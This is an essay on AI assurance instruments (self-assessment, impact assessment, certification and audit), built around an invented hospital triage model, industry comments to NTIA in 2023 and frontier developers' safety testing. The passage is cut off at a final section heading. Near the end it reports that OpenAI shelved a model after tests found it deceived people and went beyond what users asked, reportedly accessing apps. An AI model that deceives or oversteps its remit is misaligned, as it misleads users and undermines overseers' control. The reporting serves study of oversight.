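# Self-Assessment, Certification, Audit and Impact Assessment as Tools for AI Trustworthiness

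## What the four instruments are and what each is for

AI assurance means producing evidence that gives other people grounds to believe a claim about an AI system or the organisation behind it. The practice comes from accounting, where an outside firm examines a company's books so that investors need not take the company's word for its profits. Hospitals, employers, patients and regulators similarly seldom have the access or knowledge to check what AI companies claim about their products. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), a plan from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. Good assurance helps people trust a system only as much as it deserves, which sometimes means giving them a reason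 to distrust it.

Four instruments recur in laws and company practice, alongside narrower techniques such as performance testing. In a self-assessment, an organisation examines itself or a system it builds or uses. An impact assessment is a study of how a system affects, or may affect, people and their surroundings. In certification, an independent body states that a product, process or organisation met published criteria. In an audit, an auditor examines evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

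"Self-assessment" refers to who does the examining, "impact assessment" to what is examined, "certification" to the result and "audit" to the procedure, so several of these terms can apply to the same piece of work.

| Instrument | Who examines | What they examine | Against which criteria | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer or user of the system | Anything from one model to the whole organisation | Its own rules, or a law or standard that it applies to itself | Internal findings, sometimes a report or declaration |
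| Impact assessment | Usually the body responsible for the system, sometimes with outsiders | Effects on people, communities and surroundings | Rights, known harms or community expectations, often in loose terms | A document that lists risks and planned remedies |
| Certification | An independent body | A product, process, organisation or person | Published requirements | A statement that the subject met them |
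| Audit | An independent party, or the organisation's own staff in an "internal audit" | Records, behaviour and claims | A claim, contract, standard or law | A report with a conclusion |

### A hospital buys a triage model

In an invented example, a hospital wants to buy a triage model for its emergency department. The model uses each arriving patient's symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and notes to propose an urgency level from one to five, which a nurse accepts or changes. The vendor is the developer (the company that builds the system), and the hospital is the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The vendor says the model recognises 95% of the patients who need immediate care.

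Before launch, the vendor's engineers use self-assessment to find out where the model fails and whether they can repair it. Its strength is that insiders can inspect the training data, rerun old cases and question the colleague who chose the labels, at a time when outsiders may not know the product exists. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, fully acknowledges this advantage but also describes the drawbacks. A company that picks its own tests may pick the ones it expects to pass, and research cited in the study found that companies often fail to act on bad internal results. The hospital can also assess itself, for example by checking whether its nurses have had training and what they do when the software goes down.

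An impact assessment instead examines what will happen to patients and staff once the model is in use. For example, patients who speak little English might wait longer because the notes about them contain little detail, and tired nurses on night shifts might stop overruling the software. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a British research institute's survey of such methods, describes five usual components: assessors identify risks, rank them, plan remedies, arrange to monitor the remaining risks and communicate the results. Remedies can include not buying the system. Ranking is a matter of judgement and depends on whose risks count, so the choice of participants matters. The process for Britain's National Health Service includes a panel of patients, doctors and nurses.

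The hospital's purchasing office has less time, so it wants to know whether an independent body has already confirmed that the product or vendor meets requirements the hospital accepts. Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) describes this role for certification. The American research institute wrote it when the US government asked for comments on holding AI companies to account. A buyer can require the certificate in the call for bids, so that vendors know in advance what they have to meet.

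An auditor could check the vendor's figure of 95% by comparing the model's urgency levels for 4,000 past arrivals with those that senior doctors assigned, and then report whether the claim holds. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, would have an audit report also state its scope, its reasoning and the conditions under which its conclusion remains valid. Those conditions matter for software because, if the vendor updates the model next month, the auditor's conclusion will concern a product that the hospital no longer runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* also borrows the accounting term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees and the narrower job that auditors do.

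### Where the labels overlap

In the hospital's case, the people who write the impact assessment may well be the people who want to buy the model. This is common, because an impact assessment is usually a self-assessment with a particular subject. A certificate is usually based on an audit, because the certifier needs evidence before issuing it.

"Audit" has the least settled meaning of the four terms. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats an algorithmic audit as outside scrutiny, which may form part of an impact assessment. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for checks on a system's outcomes that mostly take place after deployment and are somewhat punitive. The paper prefers "assurance" for work that also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement, but acknowledges that other researchers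 call this an audit.

Researchers now use the word "audit" loosely, as a review by Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, shows. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on AI audits that reach beyond the model to its connections with other components, people or systems. Nearly three quarters of the 58 use an internal approach, more than half name no explicit auditor role, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, "evaluation" covers any activity that measures or analyses a system or its maker, with or without a standard to meet. About two thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one, and the search favoured academic outlets, so the figures reflect how researchers use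 the word better than they reflect what commercial audit firms do.

### Two ways to sort examinations

Data & Society defines an audit as a study of how a system functions within its own parameters, and an impact assessment as a study of the consequences outside them. An audit would test whether the triage model recognises 95% of urgent patients. If the hospital then cut two nursing posts because the software seemed to do their work, an impact assessment would cover that, since it could happen even if the model were perfectly accurate. Data & Society therefore argues that no instrument can fill every role. A certificate helps a buyer, but it cannot settle for a community whether a system is desirable or just, and an audit alone does not provide enough information for a democratic decision.

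This distinction is useful, though practitioners don't always follow it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, counts "sociotechnical" audits, which study a system's effect on society, as a type of audit. Some consequences become visible only when an examiner observes the system and its surroundings together. Bogen describes a project in which social scientists and the developers of a healthcare AI system conducted an open-ended study of its introduction in a hospital. They found that much depended on the nurses who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on, which a test of the model's accuracy would probably not have shown.

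Bogen sets the labels aside and places every examination on two scales. One is the breadth of the question, in four bands:

- *Exploratory*: what could go wrong with this triage model, including things nobody has thought of?
- *Structured*: what does it do to each right or harm on an established list?
- *Focused*: does it put older patients at a disadvantage, judging by data, interviews and observation?
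- *Specific*: among patients over 75 who need immediate care, does it miss fewer than 5%?

The other scale is the independence of the assessor, from low through medium to high. Besides payment, Bogen considers who decides which systems the assessor sees and which questions the assessor may ask, who controls the release of the findings, and whether the assessor hopes for more business. Two audits of hiring software illustrate the difference. HireVue hired an audit firm and required a legal agreement for access to the report, which did not disclose how much influence HireVue had over the wording. Academic researchers who audited pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. They received the money as a university research grant before they delivered results, and pymetrics could edit the findings only to protect proprietary information. Other scholars criticised even this arrangement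 for apparent conflicts of interest.

The two scales vary separately. The hospital's own staff can run a very specific test, and a patients' group with no ties to the vendor can conduct a very broad inquiry. Data & Society's distinction helps someone choose an instrument for a question, while CDT's scales are more useful for judging how much an existing report can support, whatever its title.

### Who counts as a third party

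Standards bodies classify examiners by their interest in the result. The vendor is the first party. The hospital is a second party, a category that includes customers, others with an interest, and anyone acting for them. This is the wording that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses across its management-system standards and that the European rail agency ERA reproduces. A third party, as defined in the online vocabulary Electropedia, is independent of both the product's provider and the interests of its users.

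Writers on AI often define second and third parties differently. Bogen reports a usage in which an assessor under contract to the company being reviewed is a second party, but adds that the boundary is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues require only that a third party come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. Data & Society also defines the terms by timing, with third-party audits taking place after deployment. A firm that the vendor pays to test the triage model may therefore be a third party under a standards body's definition and a second party under a researcher's. A buyer who reads "third-party audit" in a brochure still has to find out who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor was free to publish.

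Kim and colleagues note that outsiders may lack critical data, while insiders may have a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by calling for outside auditors with deep access, and it grades the confidence an audit can support on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

Accreditation is the approval of certifiers or auditors by a body above them. Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project, gives the ISO definition, under which that body attests to their competence, impartiality and consistent operation. If the triage vendor shows a certificate, the hospital can ask who accredited the certifier and for which kind of work. Accreditation concerns the certifier and gives no separate finding on the triage model.

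### Scope, criteria and the limits of a certificate

The scope of an examination is the product, version, setting and period it covers. A vendor may hold a sound certificate for how it manages software projects that doesn't cover the error rate of the triage model. Mistakes of scope also happen in research. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, that reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects), and not how doctors used the output.

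Criteria are the claims, standards or rules against which an examiner judges the subject. They are one of five elements that CDEI adopts from accounting. The triage audit has all five: three parties (the vendor, the auditor and the hospital that relies on the result), a subject (the model's urgency levels), a criterion (the model misses at most 5% of patients who need immediate care), evidence (the 4,000 records) and a conclusion.

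Without a criterion, the auditor can still report that the model missed 4% of urgent patients, most of them elderly people with vague symptoms. The hospital can use that finding, for example, to warn its nurses or ask the vendor for a better version. But nobody can say that the model passed, because it had no criterion to meet. A second auditor who used a different panel of doctors to judge true urgency might find that the model missed 7%, and neither auditor would be wrong.

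In one real case, an independent monitor reviewed the lending company Upstart to see whether there was a model as accurate as the baseline but less unfavourable to protected groups. The monitor and the company had plenty of data, but Bogen reports that they reached an impasse over the proper method, particularly how to treat statistical uncertainty.

Certification cannot work without specified requirements. The International Accreditation Forum, which closed in January 2026, gave the standard definition of certification in *What is certification?* (2021) as "third-party attestation". Gaia-X's *Attestation* defines attestation as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements, so without those requirements the statement has no content. Even when requirements are specified, the same entry notes that an attestation is not by itself a legal guarantee.

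CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes compliance assurance from risk assurance. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and needs independent third parties. Risk assurance, which includes impact assessment, is an open inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. Outsiders may contribute expertise, but CDEI does not require independence. CDEI saw the lack of commonly accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance in AI, and doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted in every context. Even when criteria are agreed, a threshold can be arbitrary, and a company can learn to meet it without fixing the underlying problem.

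### Three uses

People use all four instruments for three purposes. The first is internal improvement, in which those who build or run a system find and correct its faults. The second is public documentation, which lets outsiders learn what a system is for, how its makers tested it and what they expect it to do. The third is external verification, in which someone independent confirms or rejects a claim. Bogen lists four goals: inform, evaluate, communicate and change. "Inform" belongs mostly with internal improvement and "communicate" with public documentation. "Evaluate" can belong with improvement or verification, depending on who needs the answer. "Change" applies to all three purposes, because nearly everyone who proposes an assessment assumes that it will put pressure on somebody to reduce the risk, although they disagree about where that pressure will come from.

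The purposes can conflict. The vendor's engineers will probably list faults most frankly if they expect only colleagues to read the list. Bogen reports that company lawyers may resist written assessments for fear that a regulator or litigant will later demand them. Yet Data & Society warns that unless a company commits at the outset to making its assessments accessible, it may withhold the unflattering ones. Both concerns can apply to the same document. Verification creates another conflict because it works best with a narrow question and a threshold that the parties fixed beforehand, while the engineers may learn most from a fault that no one thought to include in the criteria.

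## What industry told the US government about the tradeoffs

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, asked the public 34 questions about how to hold AI companies to account (Federal Register, 2023). In Question 2, it asked whether certifications, audits and assessments are valuable mostly because they lead outsiders to trust a system or mostly because they change how the organisation works internally, and how the answer should affect policy. NTIA also asked whether these instruments might backfire, what they cost, and how the shortage of measurable standards affected their use.

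NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. Its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published the following March, attributes about 1,250 of them to private individuals and about 175 to organisations. Roughly 48% of the organisations were companies or trade associations, 37% were advocacy groups and 15% were universities or other research bodies. Many of the industry commenters stood to pay for audits, sell them or write the standards behind them, and their answers tend to follow those interests.

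### Trust outside or change inside

Holistic AI sells companies software and audits for controlling their AI systems. According to the notes in *Independent Evaluations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report, it described a certificate as a public-facing document about, for example, a system's reliability. It said an internal assessment helps the people who research, design and monitor the system make better decisions. It added that internal assessments leave logs, databases and registers, which an impartial auditor can later use as evidence. On this account, a company doesn't have to choose between the two purposes, because the records that help its engineers also help the auditor. Holistic AI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells products for both purposes.

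The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit that certifies AI systems, drew up a table of the tradeoffs among types of evaluation. It said that all of them promote trust by letting outsiders verify something, and that all can change internal processes. It also offered a rule of thumb, which Goodman quotes, that the case for a rigorous independent audit gets stronger as the potential harm gets more likely and larger.

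Accounting firms, which would like to examine AI systems as they examine company accounts, also saw the two purposes as compatible. Ernst & Young wrote that verification can win customers' trust and expose weak processes inside a company. PwC proposed a two-stage procedure in which a company's managers assert compliance with a named standard and an outside firm then examines that assertion. It also wanted a rule requiring every company either to disclose its third-party assurance or to explain that it has had none. A company could still decline an audit, but it would have to say so publicly, which would probably send more clients to firms like PwC.

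BSA | The Software Alliance is a lobby group for companies that sell software to other businesses, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. In its *Comments on the National Information and Telecommunications Administration AI Accountability Policy*, BSA argued that impact assessments are valuable mainly because they lead an organisation to examine its own practices rigorously and then change them. In its view, outside trust is a secondary benefit, which arises because customers know that the assessment took place and that regulators can ask for it during an investigation.

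BSA therefore asked Congress to require impact assessments from both developers and deployers for every high-risk use of AI, before launch and every year afterwards, with an update whenever the purpose or the type of input data changes materially. The assessments would stay confidential, and the law would not require third-party audits. BSA was asking for regulation, but the duty it proposed is similar to one many companies already perform under privacy laws, and it would spare BSA's members outside scrutiny. To support its choice, BSA cited "a recent report on AI accountability" that lists the advantages of impact assessments over other tools. Workday, a BSA member, published that report with the consultancy Access Partnership.

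In *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby, describes assessments as a way to find risks and correct them before deployment. It prefers voluntary frameworks and expresses "strong apprehensions" about any mandatory third-party audit. It allows that some certification might suit higher-risk uses, but by this it means a document in which the developer explains the standards it holds itself to. Most people would call that a declaration, since no independent body takes part.

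Some companies proposed more than their lobby did. IBM, which sells AI systems and consulting, proposed that every deployer make a quick initial assessment of the potential for harm. For high-risk uses, IBM wanted deployers to document the work in detail, keep the record for a minimum period and make it auditable, so they would know from the start that an outsider might read it. Microsoft praised impact assessments and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). It also proposed government licences for the most capable foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, with testing by internal and external experts before release. OpenAI also supported licences for future models, but preferred voluntary commitments on testing in the meantime. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, objected that a licence would act as a "regulatory moat" around large companies,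 as NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) records. If so, licences would have protected both Microsoft and OpenAI from smaller competitors.

Google DeepMind wanted sector regulators to oversee AI with guidance from a central agency, and warned that the meaning of accountability terms would vary by country, sector and use. By contrast, SIIA (2023), a trade association of software and information companies, considered an agreed definition of accountability essential and thought the lack of one made policy hard to develop.

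Two commenters cared more about what an audit should test. Trail of Bits, a company that audits the security of critical software, argued that auditors should check verifiable claims about what a system is supposed to do in a defined setting, instead of running narrow benchmarks. It called the conditions under which a system is meant to behave properly its "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars. For the hospital's triage model, the domain might be adults who arrive at an emergency department with complete notes. A good result there would not show whether the model works for children. ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria and trains auditors, noted that auditors might be liable for false assurance, as in finance, so it wanted audit questions to be as close as possible to yes or no.

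### Does publication make an assessment less candid?

BSA's case for confidentiality is the most developed argument in the comments for keeping internal improvement apart from public documentation. It can be set out in four steps:

1. An impact assessment is valuable because staff look hard for what could go wrong and write it down.
2. If the company expects the public to read the result, it has a reason to look less hard or write down less.
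3. A published assessment will therefore report fewer problems than a confidential one.
4. Since the company repairs what it finds, confidentiality leaves the public better protected.

BSA states the claims about disclosure explicitly and largely assumes the final step. NTIA found the worry about disclosure reasonable. It wrote that pressure on firms to open themselves to outside scrutiny may well work against rigorous self-examination, and noted that an association of property insurers had made the same point. This worry also fits the observation that company lawyers resist written assessments because they fear litigation.

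However, BSA gave no example of an assessment that became less thorough because it would be published. It could have looked for one among the privacy impact assessments that European and several US state laws require, but it cited those only to show that companies already know how to do such assessments.

BSA's proposal would still leave whoever writes an assessment with a reason to hold back, because regulators could obtain it in an investigation and impose penalties. A cautious lawyer would probably worry about regulators at least as much as about journalists. Keeping assessments from the public removes some of the reason to hold back, but perhaps not most of it. BSA seems to have recognized this problem, because it also opposed giving assessments to regulators before they ask.

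The link between finding risks and fixing them is even weaker. NTIA observed that the effect of an internal evaluation depends on how the findings are shared within the company and how much management cares about them. BSA recommended safeguards, including several layers of internal review, briefings for senior leaders, and checks by employees who had no part in building the system. These would help, but the reviewers would still work for the company that wants to sell the product. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest". IEEE also has an interest, since it writes technical standards and runs a certification programme for AI ethics.

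In place of access to confidential assessments, BSA suggested that companies "self-certify" that they have completed one. BSA thought this would assure stakeholders that somebody had identified and addressed the risks, but a company can complete an assessment without fixing the faults it finds. Suppose the triage vendor's assessment lists three serious faults and the managers repair one. The vendor can truthfully declare that it has completed an assessment, and the hospital can't tell it from a competitor that repaired all three.

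Data & Society defended public access, arguing that it makes an assessment more likely to change a system's design. It cited environmental law, which requires those who propose a project to publish an impact statement and provides a period for public comment. It also gave a reason to publish even if BSA is right about candour. Developers may well define a system's uses too narrowly and evaluate it badly, but once they publish the evaluation, people can see what it left out and contest it. This reply does not show that published assessments are as frank as private ones, and the environmental precedent shows only that compulsory publication is workable. Neither side measured candour, so the size of publication's effect on it remains unknown.

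Secrecy also hinders examinations that outsiders might carry out. Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products and publishes the results, told NTIA that the type of audit a researcher can perform depends heavily on the information available. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, went further in a joint paper with AI Now and Accountable Tech, which NTIA quotes. They argued that companies should have to prove their AI products are not harmful, so that users and underfunded agencies do not have to prove that they are. A confidential assessment could hardly meet that burden, because outsiders would not see the proof.

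Several commenters described options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studied dangerous capabilities in advanced models, accepted internal evaluation where a company could not easily or safely give outsiders access. It said the company should in that case state publicly which capabilities it looks for, how it tests for them and what it would do if it found them. Staff could then keep frank working notes private while the public learned whether the company was asking serious questions. Data & Society thought developers might submit a summary to a government agency, and the agency would make parts of the documentation public.

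The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed the legal fear by proposing that any law on algorithmic bias include an affirmative defence for a company that has tested itself and taken active steps to correct what it found. This would reward candour without requiring secrecy, but people harmed by the company's system might find it harder to win a case.

### Must audits wait for standards?

BSA objected to compulsory audits because it considered the field immature. In 2023, it wrote, there were few agreed standards for AI audits, no professional body governed AI auditors, and companies had no reliable way to pick a competent one. Auditors would therefore use different benchmarks, and companies could choose the auditor with the most favourable criteria, methods and scope, which would make audits unreliable. BSA concluded that the law should require impact assessments instead, since these do not depend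 on technical standards.

Consensus standards for AI assurance were in fact scarce, and people on both sides of the argument accepted this. PwC wrote that without a generally accepted body of standards, the word "audit" doesn't tell readers how much work the auditor did or how much assurance the findings carry. PwC had reason to stress the point, since an established accounting firm can meet demanding professional standards more easily than a new competitor can. Salesforce, a business software company and BSA member, expected standard definitions and methods to make audits more consistent. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) called the shortage of consensus standards a barrier to assurance, perhaps an especially high one for foundation models.

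Critics of industry were just as worried about lenient auditors. Open MIC, a non-profit that works with investors, warned that companies would "social wash" their AI assessments unless standards were mandatory. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that people could be more certain that audits were not "audit-washing" (using weak criteria to make a system look better than it is) only with the right incentives, real independence and sufficient access. Another commenter, Farley, thought that markets, if they affected audits at all, would probably reward lax ones.

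The same fear that led BSA to argue against mandatory audits led Farley and Open MIC to argue for rules. Farley concluded that government should strengthen auditors' independence, and Open MIC concluded that standards should be mandatory.

They have the stronger argument. Companies can shop for auditors partly because standards are lacking, but also because they choose their own auditors. Even with perfect standards, a company could look for the firm that interprets them most generously. Data & Society noted that formally independent auditors may soften their conclusions to keep a good reputation with industry, and it proposed alternative funding or pooled resources for their work. Those changes also don't have to wait for a technical standard. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, had already tested what happens when a factory no longer chooses and pays its own auditor.

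The other reason is that BSA's alternative has a worse version of the same defect. If it is dangerous to let a company choose its examiner and criteria when standards are missing, letting the company examine itself is at least as dangerous. As Data & Society pointed out, developers will inevitably assess their own systems, and what matters is whether they alone may choose the metrics. BSA could answer that a weak audit misleads people, whereas nobody mistakes a self-assessment for independent verification. That is a fair point about labels, but it is hard to reconcile with BSA's suggestion that a self-certified assessment should reassure the public.

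Not every audit needs a general standard, either. An auditor can test the company's own claim, such as the triage vendor's figure of 95%, without any agreement on how accurate triage software ought to be. Goodman adds that such checks are well suited to yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law already provides remedies for false commercial claims. But the company writes the claim and may keep it modest or vague, in which case an honest audit will confirm only a weak claim. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of trade unions, raised a similar objection to certification, which it said usually shows only that a developer followed guidelines set by the developer or its industry.

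NTIA reported that standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC usually take about three years from proposal to publication. Such bodies may never answer some of the questions, because they hesitate to settle disputes about values. The Center for Democracy & Technology gave the example of a bias audit standard, which may have to specify how much a system's performance can differ by race or gender before the system counts as biased. For the same reason, Trail of Bits wanted legislatures and regulators to set acceptable levels of risk.

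Industry also has more influence over standards than other groups do. NTIA could not view at least one draft AI standard without membership in a standards body, and it calculated that buying the standards that commenters cited would cost more than $1,700. If audits must wait for standards and industry has the largest part in writing them, industry has considerable control over when audits can begin.

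The part of BSA's argument that holds up is mostly about the shortage of qualified auditors. GovAI, a research centre that supported compulsory third-party audits for developers of foundation models, admitted that only a few individuals and organisations had the expertise to audit the most advanced models. A law that required thousands of audits within a few months would probably have produced many superficial ones. But Protofect, another commenter, noted that companies have few incentives to commission external audits unless the law or their clients demand them, so without a mandate the profession might grow very slowly. The shortage is a reason to phase in a requirement, starting with the riskiest systems, but a weak reason to have no requirement at all.

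EPIC and its partners rejected both positions. They distrusted any regime that relies mainly on auditing, particularly auditing by the company itself or by a contractor. They argued that such schemes tend to strengthen the leading companies, overburden small ones and undercut regulators. They believed better audits would not remove the need for legal duties that regulators can enforce.

### Trade secrets and cost

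Besides its complaint about standards, BSA warned that outside auditors may need confidential business information or customers' personal data, that access to the AI system can create a security risk, and that contracts may forbid companies to share the data. Internal assessments avoid most of these problems, which could make a considerable difference to a small company that processes sensitive records.

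OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, proposed "structured transparency", which would let auditors put specific questions to a system without receiving all the underlying data. Goodman lists it among the ways to reduce the cost of audits. It would work better for measuring how often the triage model misses urgent cases than for an open-ended search for faults, in which the auditor does not yet know what to ask.

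The figures on cost were poor. The Chamber's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, listed the main expenses as technical, legal and social expertise, creating and labelling data, and computing power. The Certification Working Group, which supported mandatory accountability measures, considered the costs modest compared with the total cost of development. The Chamber's estimate and the Group's view could both be right, since a bill that is trivial for Microsoft might ruin a start-up. Trail of Bits complained that AI developers had supplied no evidence of what accountability would cost them, so nobody could judge whether the burden was disproportionate to the benefit.

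### What NTIA recommended

NTIA wanted both self-assessments and independent evaluations. It thought self-assessments benefit from access to relevant material, were more mature than independent evaluations at the time, and often provide the starting point for an audit. But it considered them unlikely to be sufficient, because a company may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would and because independent checks on management have proved necessary in other fields. NTIA concluded in *AI System Evaluations* (2024) that audits are probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model.

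It also listed what an audit should cover. The table shows this list alongside the invented case of the hospital's triage model.

| Area | What the auditor asks | For the triage model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Is the system fit for purpose where people will use it, and do its performance, processes and controls match what the company says? | Does it recognise 95% of urgent patients in this hospital? |
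| Risk | Has the system reduced the risks to everyone affected far enough, in the judgement of independent evaluators or by a suitable benchmark? | Do patients who speak little English wait longer? |
| Data | Are the data of adequate origin, quality, relevance and breadth, and does the organisation govern them properly? | Do the training records cover the kinds of patients who come here? |
| Controls | Does the organisation consult those affected, monitor the system, deal with new risks and give an uninvolved decision-maker the power to intervene? | Can a senior doctor outside the project stop its use? |
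| Communication | Are the records complete, the public disclosures plain and the outputs explainable, and does the company contribute to a database of incidents? | Can a nurse find out why a patient received level four? |

The first row is enough on its own when an audit only tests claims. The other rows go well beyond Data & Society's definition of an audit and include matters it would leave to an impact assessment, such as whether anyone consulted the affected communities. They also rely heavily on the words "adequate" and "sufficient", so an auditor who follows the list knows what to examine but not what counts as a pass. NTIA accepted that some audits would weigh many factors without a common standard, but insisted that auditors then disclose their scope and methods so that readers can compare the results.

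Goodman recommends that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk systems. Some systems should be evaluated both before and after release. Goodman concedes to BSA and its allies that the field may be too immature for immediate audits of every high-risk system, and that requirements may need a delayed start, but expects "forcing functions", meaning rules that create demand, to make the field mature sooner. The government would help with test data, computing power, training and guidelines for certifying auditors, and would keep a national registry of the audits that companies can disclose.

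Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, gave reporters a narrower version. He said the government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect users' physical safety or health, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). That would include the triage model but perhaps not a system that screens job applicants, although NTIA's report also covers systems that threaten people's rights.

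Opponents of mandatory audits maintained their position. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024) that American policy should encourage businesses to hire AI developers and engineers instead of auditors and lawyers. Omaar also said that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a changing technology.

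NTIA could only recommend measures, which required action by federal agencies and, in some cases, new powers from Congress. Much of the standards work it counted on came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. No general federal requirement to audit high-risk AI systems followed. The dispute over compulsory audits continued in the states, including Illinois, which passed a law in 2026 requiring outside audits of large frontier developers.

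## Frontier AI developers assessing their own models

Because developers have no federal duty to commission audits, most of what the public knows about the dangers of the most capable models comes from the frontier developers, the companies that build them. Each assesses its models under its own document, usually called a "safety framework". In it, the developer describes the catastrophes it wants to prevent and sets thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model could contribute seriously to such a catastrophe. Before a release, staff test the model, compare the results with the thresholds and judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. Company leaders then decide whether to release the model. The company also publishes a system card, a long report on what the model can do, how it misbehaved in tests and which safeguards it has.

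The thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concern severe harms, which it defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A triage model that repeatedly gave urgent patients low priority could kill people and still fall far short of this definition. The framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, according to The Decoder. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides.

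### Claude Opus 5.5, from threshold to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, follows the same steps under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making novel ones.

Anthropic ran a range of tests on Opus 5.5. In one exercise, participants worked on a research problem with the model's help, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 8.4 working days without it. Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model from reaching CB-2. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited how far the model could replace scarce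 human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for two earlier models.

The card contains similar judgements on other dangers:

| Question | Judgement on Opus 5.5 | Grounds or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Can it replace Anthropic's researchers, or has AI doubled the pace of the company's AI development? | No | It is far from replacing staff, and internal measures show no sustained doubling |
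| Could it cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims its developer did not intend (misalignment)? | The risk is low | Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives the full argument |
| Can it develop new kinds of cyberattack? | No sign of it | Anthropic still set a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards |

Anthropic also published unfavourable results. When testers ran Opus 5.5 as an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) without the extra safeguards of the finished product, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. It also did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Published assessments can therefore contain bad news, contrary to a strong version of BSA's candour argument, though outsiders cannot tell how much more a private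 version would contain.

### Decisions that changed after testing

Bogen noted that companies often ignore bad internal results, but OpenAI acted on them more than once in 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in its upcoming Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based this on internal evaluations and responded with more testing and a pause in internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

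By 1 September OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level, its first model to be rated that high. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

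OpenAI had planned to add the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had dropped the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back for directions, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

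OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer's self-assessment can stop a product, because the decision was expensive. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people expected the model to be much better at working without human help. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the suspicion that the company wanted to make its technology look impressively dangerous, but this doesn't fit well with signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

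Still, paying customers would notice and dislike deception and overreach, so OpenAI had some commercial reason not to release. A model that serves its customers well but endangers other people is a harder test of self-assessment. Anthropic faced something closer to that in April 2026, when it decided against general release of its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as described in the model's *System Card* (2026).

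These cases don't show how often developers act on bad results. The public hears about a cancelled release if the company announces it or somebody leaks it, and OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. A model that narrowly passed when it should have failed would get no such coverage.

### Access, speed and expertise

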